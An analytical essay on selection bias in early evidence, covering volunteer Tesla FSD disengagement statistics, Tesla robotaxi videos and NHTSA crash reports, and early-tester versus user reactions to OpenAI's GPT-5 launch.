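Musk has also cited the tracker. In January 2025 he praised a rise in highway miles from 85 on version 12.5 to 724 on version 13.2 as "what exponential improvement looks like". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing*, pointed out that the older figure included builds from before Tesla changed how the software drove on highways. Counting only builds after that change, the improvement was much closer to linear. Version 13.2 also ran only on newer cars.

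Hetzner gave these figures, along with Martinez's city figures of 21 and 40, as miles per critical intervention, but they are more likely miles per disengagement of any kind. Version 12.5's overall figure has to lie between its city figure of 21 miles and its highway figure of 85. Yet Electrek's *Elon Musk-approved Tesla Full Self-Driving dataset doubled* put version 12.5 at 183 miles per critical disengagement.

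That February article also showed how quickly an early figure can change. When Musk praised the highway result, volunteers had logged about 8,000 miles on version 13, and the figure was 723 miles per critical disengagement. By the time they had logged almost twice as many miles, it had fallen to 624. The overall figure was 489, about 2.7 times that of version 12.5. Tesla had promised a five- to sixfold improvement.

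Electrek took Musk's approval as confirmation that the tracker roughly matches Tesla's internal data. The argument is weak because Musk could have shared a flattering outside number whether or not it matched Tesla's own.

### The rise and fall of version 14

Tesla began releasing version 14 to some customers in October 2025. That month, Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported an average of 732 miles per critical disengagement over a little more than 4,000 logged miles, which implies six critical disengagements. The average later rose much higher and then fell.

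In March 2026 Gordon Johnson, an analyst at GLJ Research, said the tracker's city figure had peaked at 4,109 miles with v14.1 in October and dropped to 809 after v14.2 came out. *Teslas FSD safety metrics sharply deteriorating says analyst* reported that Johnson contrasted this with the 30,000 city miles Waymo reached before removing its safety drivers. He was comparing volunteers' own judgements, on roads they chose, with a company's test programme in mapped cities.

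Others have put the peak at 9,300 city miles, a figure from a blogger who in 2026 downloaded the data behind the tracker's public charts, including records for 387 testers. The blog post labels the figure as city miles, but in its chart data the peak is 9,263 miles for all roads and 4,109 for city roads alone. The city figure matches Johnson's, so the two peaks are the same episode measured on different roads.

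The table shows the tracker's figures from that download. The last two columns give the share of drives with at least one critical disengagement, including and excluding testers who had logged under 50 miles.

| Version | Miles per critical disengagement, all roads | City only | Drives with a critical disengagement, testers with 50 miles or more | Drives with a critical disengagement, all testers |
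|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 273 | 129 | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The city figure for v14.2 is lower than Johnson's 809, presumably because volunteers kept adding drives after March. Even so, v14.2 scored more than three times as high as version 13.2 on both distance measures, and its results look like a collapse only when compared with v14.1.

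The v14.1 figure is hard to reconcile with Electrek's October report. If all six of the early events stayed in the data, volunteers must have logged about 55,600 miles on v14.1 to raise the average to 9,263 miles per event. They may have, but the blogger's chart shows the mileage figures next to percentages that exclude testers with under 50 miles. If the mileage figures also exclude those testers, some of the October events may have dropped out.

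### Did new users cause the fall?

The blogger considered three explanations for the fall: new users, worse software and too few events. Tesla had given v14.1 only to early-access users, but offered v14.2 as a free 30-day trial on about 1.5 million cars in North America. Newcomers might take over sooner than practised testers, or drive on harder roads.

The blogger compared the results with and without testers who had logged under 50 miles. Excluding them changed the share of drives free of critical disengagements by at most half a percentage point on any version, so the blogger concluded that new users did not explain the fall.

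The test can't support that conclusion because the 50-mile filter leaves plenty of newcomers in the group counted as experienced. An ordinary owner on a free trial can pass 50 miles in two days of commuting. A better test would separate people who had v14.1 from those who began with v14.2.

Half a percentage point is also a large difference when failures are this rare. On v14.1, the filter lowers the share of drives with a critical disengagement from 0.6% to 0.2%, a cut of about two thirds. Between v14.1 and v14.2, that share rises more than fivefold with the filter on, about as steeply as the mileage figure falls, but less than doubles with all testers included. Much of the apparent drop in the mileage figure may therefore come from the filter.

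Such a filter is suspect because it can remove bad experiences from the data. A tester who has a bad scare at mile 20 and stops using the software never reaches 50 miles, so the filter deletes the scare, while someone whose first 50 miles go well stays in.

None of this proves that new users caused the fall. Most people on a free trial have probably never heard of the tracker, and only those who joined it could affect its figures. But where they drove could matter as much as how they drove. In the blogger's download, miles per critical disengagement ranged from 80 in Oregon to 345 in California and 2,524 in Texas. If Texas supplied 90% of the miles and California 10%, the combined figure would be about 1,550. An even split would lower it to about 610 with no change in the software.

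### Did the software get worse?

To test this explanation, the blogger compared results for the 17 testers who had usable figures for both version 13 and version 14. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points and a median of 0.6, and 12 of the 17 improved or held steady. The blogger saw no sign in these figures that the software had become worse.

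But this comparison treats version 14 as a single version. The question was whether v14.2 was worse than v14.1, which could be true even if both were better than version 13.

The way the 17 were chosen is also a problem. The tracker's data gave no rate for testers without any critical disengagements, and the blogger treated these testers as missing, so the 17 include only people who had at least one critical disengagement on each version. Someone who went from three on version 13 to none on version 14 is left out, and so is someone who went from none to three. Leaving out these people, whose experience changed most, makes it harder to find a change in either direction.

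The requirement also distorts the scores of the testers who remain. A tester with one critical disengagement has 95% clean drives after 20 drives and 99.5% after 200, so a tester could appear to improve on version 14 just by logging more drives.

The blogger did find one real step backwards. The share of drives with no disengagement of any kind fell from 83% on v14.2 to about 65% on v14.3, though critical disengagements hardly changed. The blogger traced the drop to build 14.3.2, which had new problems with braking and navigation. That build also introduced a way to record the reason for a disengagement, which may have prompted drivers to record more disengagements.

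The share began to recover with v14.3.3, but the recovery is hard to interpret for a different reason. That version added a live on-screen counter of how far the car had gone since the driver last intervened, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. Chuck Cook, the airline pilot, worried that owners would try to keep their streaks going. If they do, takeovers become rarer even if the software is no better.

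### Were there too few events?

The blogger thought the v14.1 peak most likely came from a few unusually clean drives. Plotting each build separately showed that the early ones had few drives and extreme values. As volunteers logged more miles, the figure settled at roughly 1,500 to 2,000 miles, which the blogger took to be its true level.

Chance can produce such a peak. The blog also cites a very wide confidence interval for v14.1 as direct confirmation, but the interval in the chart's underlying data is narrow, from 9,138 to 9,388 miles. An interval that narrow would require about 21,000 critical disengagements, or nearly 200 million miles of logged driving at 9,263 miles per disengagement. The interval must measure something else, so it can't be used to judge whether there were too few events.

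### A sounder calculation

A better estimate adds up every tester's events and every tester's miles before dividing. If tester *i* had *kᵢ* critical disengagements in *mᵢ* miles, the pooled rate per mile is

$$\hat{\lambda}=\frac{\sum_i k_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

and miles per critical disengagement is one divided by that. A tester with no events adds nothing to the top of the fraction but all of their miles to the bottom.

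Leaving out testers who had no critical disengagement would make a big difference, since 76% of the tester records for version 14 contain none. If 100 hypothetical testers drove 500 miles each and 24 of them had one critical disengagement each, the group would average one per 2,083 miles. Without the other 76 testers, the average would be one per 500 miles.

The estimate also needs an interval that reflects the number of events. The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur when each happens independently at a steady rate. For example, if volunteers had logged one critical disengagement in 9,300 miles, the 95% interval would run from about 1,700 to 370,000 miles per event. If the true rate were one event per 1,700 miles, there would be at most one event in 9,300 miles about 2.5% of the time. If it were one per 370,000 miles, there would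 be at least one event in that distance about 2.5% of the time.

Electrek's October figure is more informative because it is based on six events. Its interval runs from about 340 to 2,000 miles, which is consistent with either no improvement over v13.2 or the level v14.2 later reached, but not with 9,263 miles.

The same reasoning can test whether chance explains the fall. Suppose, for illustration, that volunteers logged ten critical disengagements on v14.2 in 16,420 miles, which matches its average in the table. If v14.1 had only one in 9,300 miles and the two versions were equally good, v14.1 would have had a result at least that favourable about 5% of the time. Chance would then be a reasonable explanation, especially since people noticed this version because its figure was so high. If v14.1 had six in 55,600 miles, the probability would be below one in a thousand, and chance would be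 a very unlikely explanation. The conclusion depends on how many events were used to calculate the peak figure, and neither Johnson nor the blogger gave that number.

These intervals are still too narrow, because they treat all testers as alike. Some drivers take over more readily than others, and some live on harder roads. If *M* is the total number of miles and *τ* is the spread of testers' underlying rates relative to the average, the variance in the total number of events becomes

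$$\lambda M+\tau^2\lambda^2\sum_i m_i^2$$

The first term is ordinary Poisson variation. The second grows when a few people supply most of the miles, because their habits and roads then largely determine the result.

Suppose testers average one event per 2,000 miles, and the standard deviation of their individual rates equals that average (*τ* = 1). If 100 people drive 200 miles each, the expected count is ten events, with a standard deviation of 3.3. If one person drives half of the same total distance and the other 99 share the rest, the standard deviation rises to 5.9.

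*This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) describes one such driver, David Moss, a lidar sensor salesman from Washington known for long trips in a Model 3. Adding a driver with 20,000 miles without an event to a group with ten events in 20,000 miles would double the group's figure from 2,000 to 4,000 miles per event, but the new figure would be a poor guide to what the other drivers could expect.

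An analyst can allow for this by resampling the testers. They draw names at random from the list, with repeats allowed, until the new list is as long as the original, then recalculate the pooled rate using all of each person's miles and events. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on who happened to take part. Even this method is unreliable when the data contain very few events, and if they contain none, every repetition gives a rate of zero.

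### Following the same testers

Comparing people with themselves is still a good idea, as long as the comparison includes people with no events. The blogger also compared 23 testers' drives on version 12 with their drives on version 13, around the end of 2024. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but the median change was zero and only 11 of the 23 improved. A few people with large gains must account for most of the average increase. The share of drives with no disengagement of any kind rose by 16.5 points, so the clearest gain was in the measure that included takeovers unrelated to safety.

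A comparison like this largely cancels out stable differences between testers, such as how nervous they are or whether they live in central San Francisco or rural Texas, because those differences affect both versions. New testers joining can't affect the result either.

Comparing the same drivers across versions doesn't account for changes in those drivers or their circumstances. Drivers learn which situations the software handles badly and stop using it there, or they come to trust it and take over later. They may also drive in different weather or buy a new car. Version 13 required newer hardware, so anyone with an older Tesla had to replace it to appear in the later group. The comparison also leaves out people who gave up on the software between versions, though their reasons for leaving might be the best evidence of its faults.

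The most useful comparison of v14.1 and v14.2 would follow everyone who logged v14.1, including those with no critical disengagements, and pool their miles and events on each version. If their event rate rose as much as the tracker's overall figure suggests, new users could not explain the increase. The blogger's tester records grouped all of version 14 together, so they could not be used for this comparison.

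### The latest figures

In mid-2026 the tracker showed about 1,950 miles per critical disengagement for version 14 as a whole. In May, 98.2% of logged drives had no critical disengagement.

Version 15 is now going through the same stages. Faisal (2026) reports in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that Tesla sent it to a first group of customers on 21 November 2026 and planned a wider release for December. Tesla claims 25 times fewer critical interventions, but Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company gives no baseline. Faisal cites Electrek's estimate that this would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions. That implies a baseline of about 2,000 miles, very close to the volunteers' figure for version 14.

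Early-access users will again supply the first results. To show with 95% confidence that version 15 averages at least 50,000 miles between critical disengagements, they would have to log about 150,000 miles without one. That is as much driving as the entire tracker contained in summer 2024.

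## Invited riders and crash reports at Tesla's robotaxi service

The tracker's figures depend partly on how quickly drivers take over from the software, an influence that passengers in Tesla's robotaxis did not have. The service opened in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, using ordinary Model Ys with a modified version of FSD and nobody in the driver's seat. A Tesla employee, called a safety monitor, rode in the front passenger seat and could stop the car.

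### Who rode in the first cars

Tesla started with about 10 to 20 cars and a flat fare of $4.20, according to Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi peppered with driving mistakes in Texas tests*. Only people Tesla had invited could ride. Electrek's *Whoopsie! Uh oh! Here's all of Tesla Robotaxi's goofs and gaffes* described them as 20-some Tesla influencers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla's Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior*, also mentions investors and analysts. Most of the influencers had travelled to Austin for the launch, Fortune reported, and one of the analysts, Dan Ives, was recommending Tesla shares to clients.

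Tesla chose the conditions as well as the riders. The cars ran in about 30 square miles of south Austin where the company had done extra mapping and testing. They avoided difficult intersections and didn't run in bad weather or between midnight and 6 a.m. Remote staff could help a car that got stuck.

Ives, one of the guests, told clients that the robotaxis "exceeded our expectations". Guests quoted in The Star's *Tesla invited influencers to test its robotaxi* admired how the car slowed for speed bumps and an ambulance.

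### What the riders filmed

The riders' own videos were less flattering. In one, the car handled a speed bump well but took the next one too fast, and later passed a 15 mph sign at 27 mph.

The best-known error happened on the first day, with the Tesla investor and former podcaster Rob Maurer in the back seat. The car entered an intersection in the left-turn lane with its indicator on. The steering wheel wobbled, and the car went straight into a lane for oncoming traffic, where it stayed for about six seconds while a driver behind honked. Maurer said on camera that they were on the wrong side of the double yellow lines, but that it wasn't a safety issue because no vehicles were in sight.

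Farzad Mesbahi, a former Tesla programme manager, asked to be dropped off early, and the car stopped in an intersection for about 55 seconds. Mesbahi said it should have known not to stop there. His companion said, "Opportunities for improvement". Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas, told Reuters that letting people out in such places was "pretty dangerous".

In a third video, a delivery truck began to reverse towards a robotaxi, and the safety monitor pressed a button to stop the car. Viewers can't tell from the footage what the software would have done alone. The earlier beta testers' videos had the same limitation once the driver had grabbed the wheel.

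A satisfaction survey of these riders would have given the service an excellent score, but it would have been nearly useless as evidence of safety. Their recordings were much better evidence, even though the same hand-picked fans made them. According to Electrek, the riders wanted views, so they filmed or livestreamed almost every mile. That kept the reporting ratio close to 1, and outsiders could list each error in the videos with its timestamp. The stop in the intersection, for example, comes 38 minutes into Mesbahi's video, and viewers can watch the rest to judge whether it was typical.

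Tesla published no figures for the first day, but the head of the programme, Ashok Elluswamy, posted a photo of its control room in which a screen showed 112 rides and 499 miles. If Maurer's was the only wrong-way error in those 499 miles, the 95% interval for the rate of such errors runs from one per 90 miles to one per 19,700. One day's driving was far too little to measure how often such an error happens, and Tesla had chosen the roads and conditions.

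Experts disagreed about the videos. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University had not expected so many videos of bad driving on the first day. Alain Kornhauser of Princeton thought the cars had handled the situations well, probably better than even good drivers would have. Koopman's surprise is hard to interpret, because the number of error videos also depends on how much people filmed. Over the previous two years, Austin officials had logged dozens of problems with robotaxis from Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. Those reports came from residents and authorities who happened to notice something.

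The riders' videos reached NHTSA within a day of the launch, four years after the agency had objected to limits on what beta testers could share. The videos prompted NHTSA to contact Tesla that Monday and say it was gathering more information, though a product liability lawyer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this did not amount to an investigation.

### When the service opened up

In January 2026 Tesla began offering rides without a monitor in "a few" Austin cars, according to Claims Journal (2026). By July it was also running unsupervised rides in Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Juurikas (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*, took the mileage total through the end of June from Tesla's report to shareholders. At the first day's average of 4.5 miles a ride, 2.4 million miles would be more than 500,000 rides.

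Nobody could watch that much video even if it existed, and ordinary passengers have little reason to film unless something odd happens. From then on, crash reports were a better source of evidence than passengers.

### The crashes that companies must report

In June 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires named manufacturers and operators to tell the agency about certain crashes involving automated driving. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before the Austin launch.

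A crash qualifies for reporting only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The other criteria depend on the kind of system. FSD in a customer's car counts as driver assistance because the driver must supervise it. A robotaxi counts as a driverless system even with a safety monitor on board.

| Result of the crash | Supervised driver assistance | Driverless system |
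|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle has to be towed, with none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Other property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Lesser damage, if the company's car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

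The deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of the crash, and a news story or a customer's complaint counts as notice. The company must report even if it hasn't checked the facts or thinks someone else was to blame. NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

The order removes the volunteer's choice about what to publish, but a company still can't report a crash it doesn't know about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while makers of less connected cars may learn of a crash only if the owner tells them. A maker with better data links can therefore appear to have more crashes. The agency warns against treating the reports as statistically representative of all crashes.

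### Tesla's blacked-out reports

Tesla accounts for about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert, the editor of Electrek and a frequent critic of Tesla, concedes that Tesla owners probably drive more miles with such systems than other companies' customers do. Tesla can also confirm remotely whether the software was on. The 85% share therefore doesn't show that Tesla's software is more dangerous than its rivals'.

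Tesla withholds the part of its crash reports that could explain what went wrong. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work, and the narrative of the crash. Lambert found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, and the other two items in virtually all of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of their narratives.

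The public files still contain enough detail to identify some of the crashes. They list the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day. Lambert converts the time to local time, then looks in the local news for a crash that matches on time, place, vehicle and outcome.

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, its highest monthly figure. Four of the crashes were fatal, killing seven people, and nobody had publicly linked any of the four to Tesla's software. In one, in Maryland, a Tesla turning left failed to yield to an oncoming motorcycle, and the motorcyclist, his passenger and a passenger in the Tesla died. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further matches in November.

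Owners' videos are very unlikely to capture this kind of failure. The driver may be dead, injured or facing prosecution, and the local reporter may not know that the car had been driving itself. Lambert's method also has a selection bias, because it works only for crashes that the news covered in enough detail, which favours the deadliest.

Tesla marked all four reports "verified engaged". Under the order, "engaged" includes a system that the driver switched off up to 30 seconds before the crash, so the label doesn't prove that the software was steering, let alone that it caused the crash. A report's narrative would normally clarify this.

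The record month also doesn't show that the software got worse, because more driving could explain the higher count. The monthly count rose from 135 in March to 207 in May and 209 in June before reaching 236. The reporting rules stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain the rise. Tesla uses its own mileage data to compare collision rates with and without FSD, but the order doesn't require it to give NHTSA that data.

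### Reports that came late

On 25 September 2025 NHTSA told Tesla it was investigating crash reports that the company had submitted several months or more after the crashes. The letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists more than 120 reports. When many of these crashes happened, Tesla had to report them within one or five days of receiving notice.

NHTSA had early signs that faulty communication modules in some cars had kept crash data from reaching Tesla, so it asked for a history of outages in the company's databases and data links. It had also received allegations that some crashes described in customers' claims were missing from the federal data, and it told Tesla to list any that should have been included.

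A broken module can lower the crash count just as an owner who keeps quiet out of loyalty can. The distortion may be worse if modules fail more often in certain models or in places with poor reception, because the missing crashes would then differ from the rest. Recent months also look safer than they were until late reports arrive, so July's count of 236 could still rise.

### Robotaxi crashes and miles

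The robotaxi reports were also redacted until May 2026, when Tesla released the narratives of all 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the system's fault, though some were. EVwire, which reproduced the narratives, gave the robotaxis' average speed as 5.9 mph. In one crash, a robotaxi was waiting to turn left when the car behind ran into it.

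The narratives also describe human errors. In July 2025 a car wouldn't move forward, so a remote operator took control and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek (2026) reported a third such crash, in Houston, and noted that no one can calculate a crash rate for remote takeovers because Tesla doesn't disclose how often they happen.

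The latest count comes from a newsletter by a critic of the company. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 43 crashes in NHTSA's data from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. A remote operator was driving in five of the 43, but Tesla had marked those "verified engaged" too.

Outsiders need mileage from other sources to calculate a crash rate. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported critics' calculation of 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000. Motorhead puts the driverless cars' mileage at nearly 2 million through September, which would mean about one crash per 83,000 miles. The 95% intervals, roughly 34,000 to 105,000 and 56,000 to 130,000 miles per crash, overlap so much that the two figures don't establish an improvement.

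In July 2026, Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as reported in Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. But by Motorhead's count, Tesla's cars had three driverless crashes in May and three in June. The two statements can both be true if none of the six crashes was "notable". The federal order doesn't use that word, and Tesla can define it as it likes.

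Motorhead argues that the robotaxis are getting worse, citing a rise in driverless crashes from three in July to nine in August and six in September. But the fleet was also growing fast. If the two mileage figures count the same thing, the driverless cars crashed once per 42,000 to 63,000 miles up to Tesla's July statement, depending on whether July's three crashes came before or after it. From then to the end of September, they crashed once per 90,000 to 108,000 miles. On these numbers, crashes per mile fell while crashes per month rose. The counts are small enough for chance to explain the difference, but they don't support the claim that the robotaxis are getting worse.

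Tesla's paid mileage is a poor basis for calculating a crash rate. Electrek had to estimate the figure from a chart in Tesla's shareholder update, and got about 900,000 miles for each of the first two quarters of 2026. That mileage includes the San Francisco Bay Area, where a safety driver is still at the wheel, and leaves out driving without a paying passenger, even though crashes on those drives are counted. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the first two crashes under remote control happened with no passengers on board.

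Comparing the rate with that of human drivers is even harder, because the order defines a crash very broadly. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a September 2026 report about a robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, after which a passenger said they had sought medical care. People rarely report such events, or gentle bumps into fences, so statistics on human drivers contain few of them. David Zipper, who had shared the monorail clip in 2021, wrote that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver.

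Totals alone are even less useful for comparing companies. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, compared with Tesla's 43. But Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026, according to CTV News. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026) reported that Waymo had 577 automated vehicles registered in Texas in May, while Tesla had 42.

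Tesla's newest vehicle, the Cybercab, raises the same problem. It has no steering wheel or pedals, and Tesla put it into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab had eight crashes in about two months.

### What the order does not collect

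In 2026 several organisations and individuals asked NHTSA to widen the order. The agency declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), saying that reports of near misses would add to the companies' burden and that minor "fender benders" were less likely to give it useful information. It also refused to require total mileage, explaining that the order is an early warning of possible defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can still ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

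These limits are reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but they exclude much of what enthusiasts film. Tesla's first reported robotaxi crash dates from July 2025, so the federal crash data contain nothing about the June launch. They omit the six seconds in the oncoming lane, the stop in the intersection and the monitor's intervention. The gap is wider for supervised FSD, since a customer's car can hit a fence and need a tow truck without anyone having to report it.

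Video therefore still matters to the regulator. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), shows no crashes and no reports from Tesla. Three of the four reports on file are social media posts that the petitioner included.

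## Early testers and loyal users of language models

A chatbot's bad answer leaves no physical evidence and is rarely reported to a regulator, so the first evidence about a new language model comes mostly from people who choose to write about it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, developers it had invited to try the model early praised it highly, while ChatGPT users filled a Reddit forum with complaints. Neither group was much like the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT.

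### The preview event

About two weeks before the launch, OpenAI invited five developers to its headquarters: Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak, Shawn Wang (known online as swyx) and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. Willison disclosed that he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a video release waiver, and that the group spent a couple of paid hours trying the models while a professional crew filmed.

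The invited robotaxi riders had filmed almost every mile themselves, but here the company arranged the filming, and viewers can't tell from the edited video how often the models failed during the session. The testers' reviews are better evidence, and some were fairly guarded. Willison, in *GPT-5*, called it "my new favorite model" after two weeks of use, but said it wasn't a dramatic departure from earlier models. Vo, in *An exclusive inside look at GPT-5*, compared it with the older GPT-4.1 and found the newer model strong on code and technical documents but liable to skip important questions about the business.

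Hylak and Wang gave GPT-5 the strongest praise. Their review, Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On*, called it "the closest to AGI we've ever been", meaning artificial general intelligence, and the best coding model in the world. But the review also judged GPT-5 worse at writing than GPT-4.5, and perhaps worse than GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users knew. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was promoting GPT-5 at the launch as "much better at writing". Hylak and Wang had both appeared in OpenAI's video, yet their review contradicted Altman's claim on the same day. Hylak still had an interest in the model's success, because his company had begun offering customers an agent built on GPT-5 that morning.

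Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, and the economist Tyler Cowen also had early access to GPT-5. Mollick told readers that it was "a big deal", and Cowen praised it for "my topics of interest". Their readers could not know how many other early testers had disliked it and published nothing.

### Testing a new model on old failures

Hylak's co-founder, Alexis Gauba, keeps a list of tasks that models have failed at. The review's first coding example was a conflict between software packages that neither OpenAI's o3 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had resolved. GPT-5 fixed it on its first attempt. Wang had a similar experience at the filming with code he had been stuck on for months, despite dozens of hours with Anthropic's coding tool.

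Results like these show that GPT-5 could do something useful that its users had failed to get from other models. They are a poor measure of how much better it was, because picking tasks that the old model failed sets the old model's score to zero. Suppose two models each solve 70% of tasks, and luck alone decides which ones. The new model will still solve 70% of the tasks the old one failed, so a tester would see an increase from 0 to 70% between two equally good models. Giving the old model a second try would reveal the mistake, since it would also solve 70% of those tasks.

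Hylak and Wang also made a fairer comparison, in which several models built the same new website. At first, o3 produced only a plan, Claude Opus 4 built a prototype without a database, and Claude Opus 4.1 ran into errors that took several rounds to fix. GPT-5's version worked immediately. No model had failed this task beforehand, so the choice of task did not favor GPT-5, but it was only one task.

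The filming convinced Wang that people needed better tests than their favourite quick checks. Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* describes the blind comparison he and his colleagues set up, in which the maintainers of open-source projects rate models' work on real tasks in their own code. The raters don't know which model they are judging, so they can't favour the one they are excited about.

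### One name for several models

Most people used GPT-5 through ChatGPT, where the name covered several models and a program called a router chose which one answered. Some were fast and cheap, while others were slower and reasoned before replying, as Goldman (2025) explained in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. The router broke on launch day. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman said it was out of action "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result.

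After the router was repaired, users still got different models. Mollick complained, in a post Willison quoted, that a person who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, perhaps within a single conversation. In rankings published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-5 came first at its highest reasoning setting but below GPT-4.1 at its lowest.

Even after GPT-5 launched, most ChatGPT users did not use a reasoning model on a given day, according to figures from Altman that Willison also quoted. The share who did rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. Mowshowitz concluded that the reasoning version of GPT-5 was a substantial upgrade over o3, but that the fast version, apart from its personality, was not much better than GPT-4o. An enthusiastic developer and a disappointed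 casual user could therefore both have described their experience accurately. The average answer may even have improved while users were complaining, since more people than before were using a reasoning model.

The product also kept changing. Subscribers to the Plus plan started with 200 reasoning messages a week and soon had 3,000, so a fair complaint about the limit could be out of date a few days later. In his first collection of reactions, Mowshowitz warned that it was often unclear which version people were reacting to.

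### Theo Browne's reversal

Browne, who makes YouTube videos about programming, loved GPT-5 when he tested it. According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, many people hated it after the launch and called him a shill, and he explained in a video that the released GPT-5 was not the one he had tried. Wang also noted that Browne "changed tune post release".

OpenAI may have changed the model between the preview and the launch, but Browne could have had a worse experience even if it hadn't. Hylak wrote after the launch that GPT-5 in ChatGPT differed from GPT-5 in the API, which developers use to connect the model to their own software. He still thought the model was fantastic in the right set-up, but called ChatGPT "really bad right now". He added that many companies had just swapped GPT-5 into products they had built around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and that getting good results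 would take more than that.

Birchtree suggested that the event itself may have made Browne more enthusiastic, though Browne denied it. The blog's author admitted to also having been far more excited when recording a podcast in a special room at a conference than on an ordinary call. Both this explanation and Browne's own could be true, and a reader with only Browne's two verdicts could not tell how much each contributed.

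Wang kept his high opinion of GPT-5. He argued that most early critics had not used it for real work, and that people came to view it more favourably over the following month, as he had expected. But OpenAI had improved its coding tools in the meantime and was releasing a new version of the model for them, so the later praise doesn't prove that the critics were wrong about what was available at launch.

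According to Birchtree, Browne seemed to conclude that being genuine was not worth the abuse. Galileo Russell's promise to be more selective after the monorail video would have made Tesla's software look better. If reviewers who like a model keep quiet to avoid insults, the reporting ratio moves the other way and the model looks worse than it is.

### The campaign for GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described how complaints filled the r/ChatGPT forum almost immediately. Some users had lost a tool they depended on for work, and others something closer to a companion. One user wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them "through anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life". The day after the launch, Altman promised that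 Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o.

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when the Reddit post received its ten thousand upvotes, a high count for Reddit but only one upvote for every 70,000 users. People who had lost a favourite model had much more reason to post than people who had barely noticed the change. Complaining also took little effort. An OpenAI employee known as Roon received quite a few private messages asking for GPT-4o's return and thought GPT-4o had clearly written many of them.

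Selected complaints also had sources other than attachment to GPT-4o. Colin Fraser, who searches for questions that make language models look as stupid as possible, drew 26.8 million views with a post about GPT-5. Mowshowitz thought such checks were worth doing but pointed out that Fraser picks the examples to make the models fail. Such examples show that a fault exists, and the number of views reflects how entertaining the fault is.

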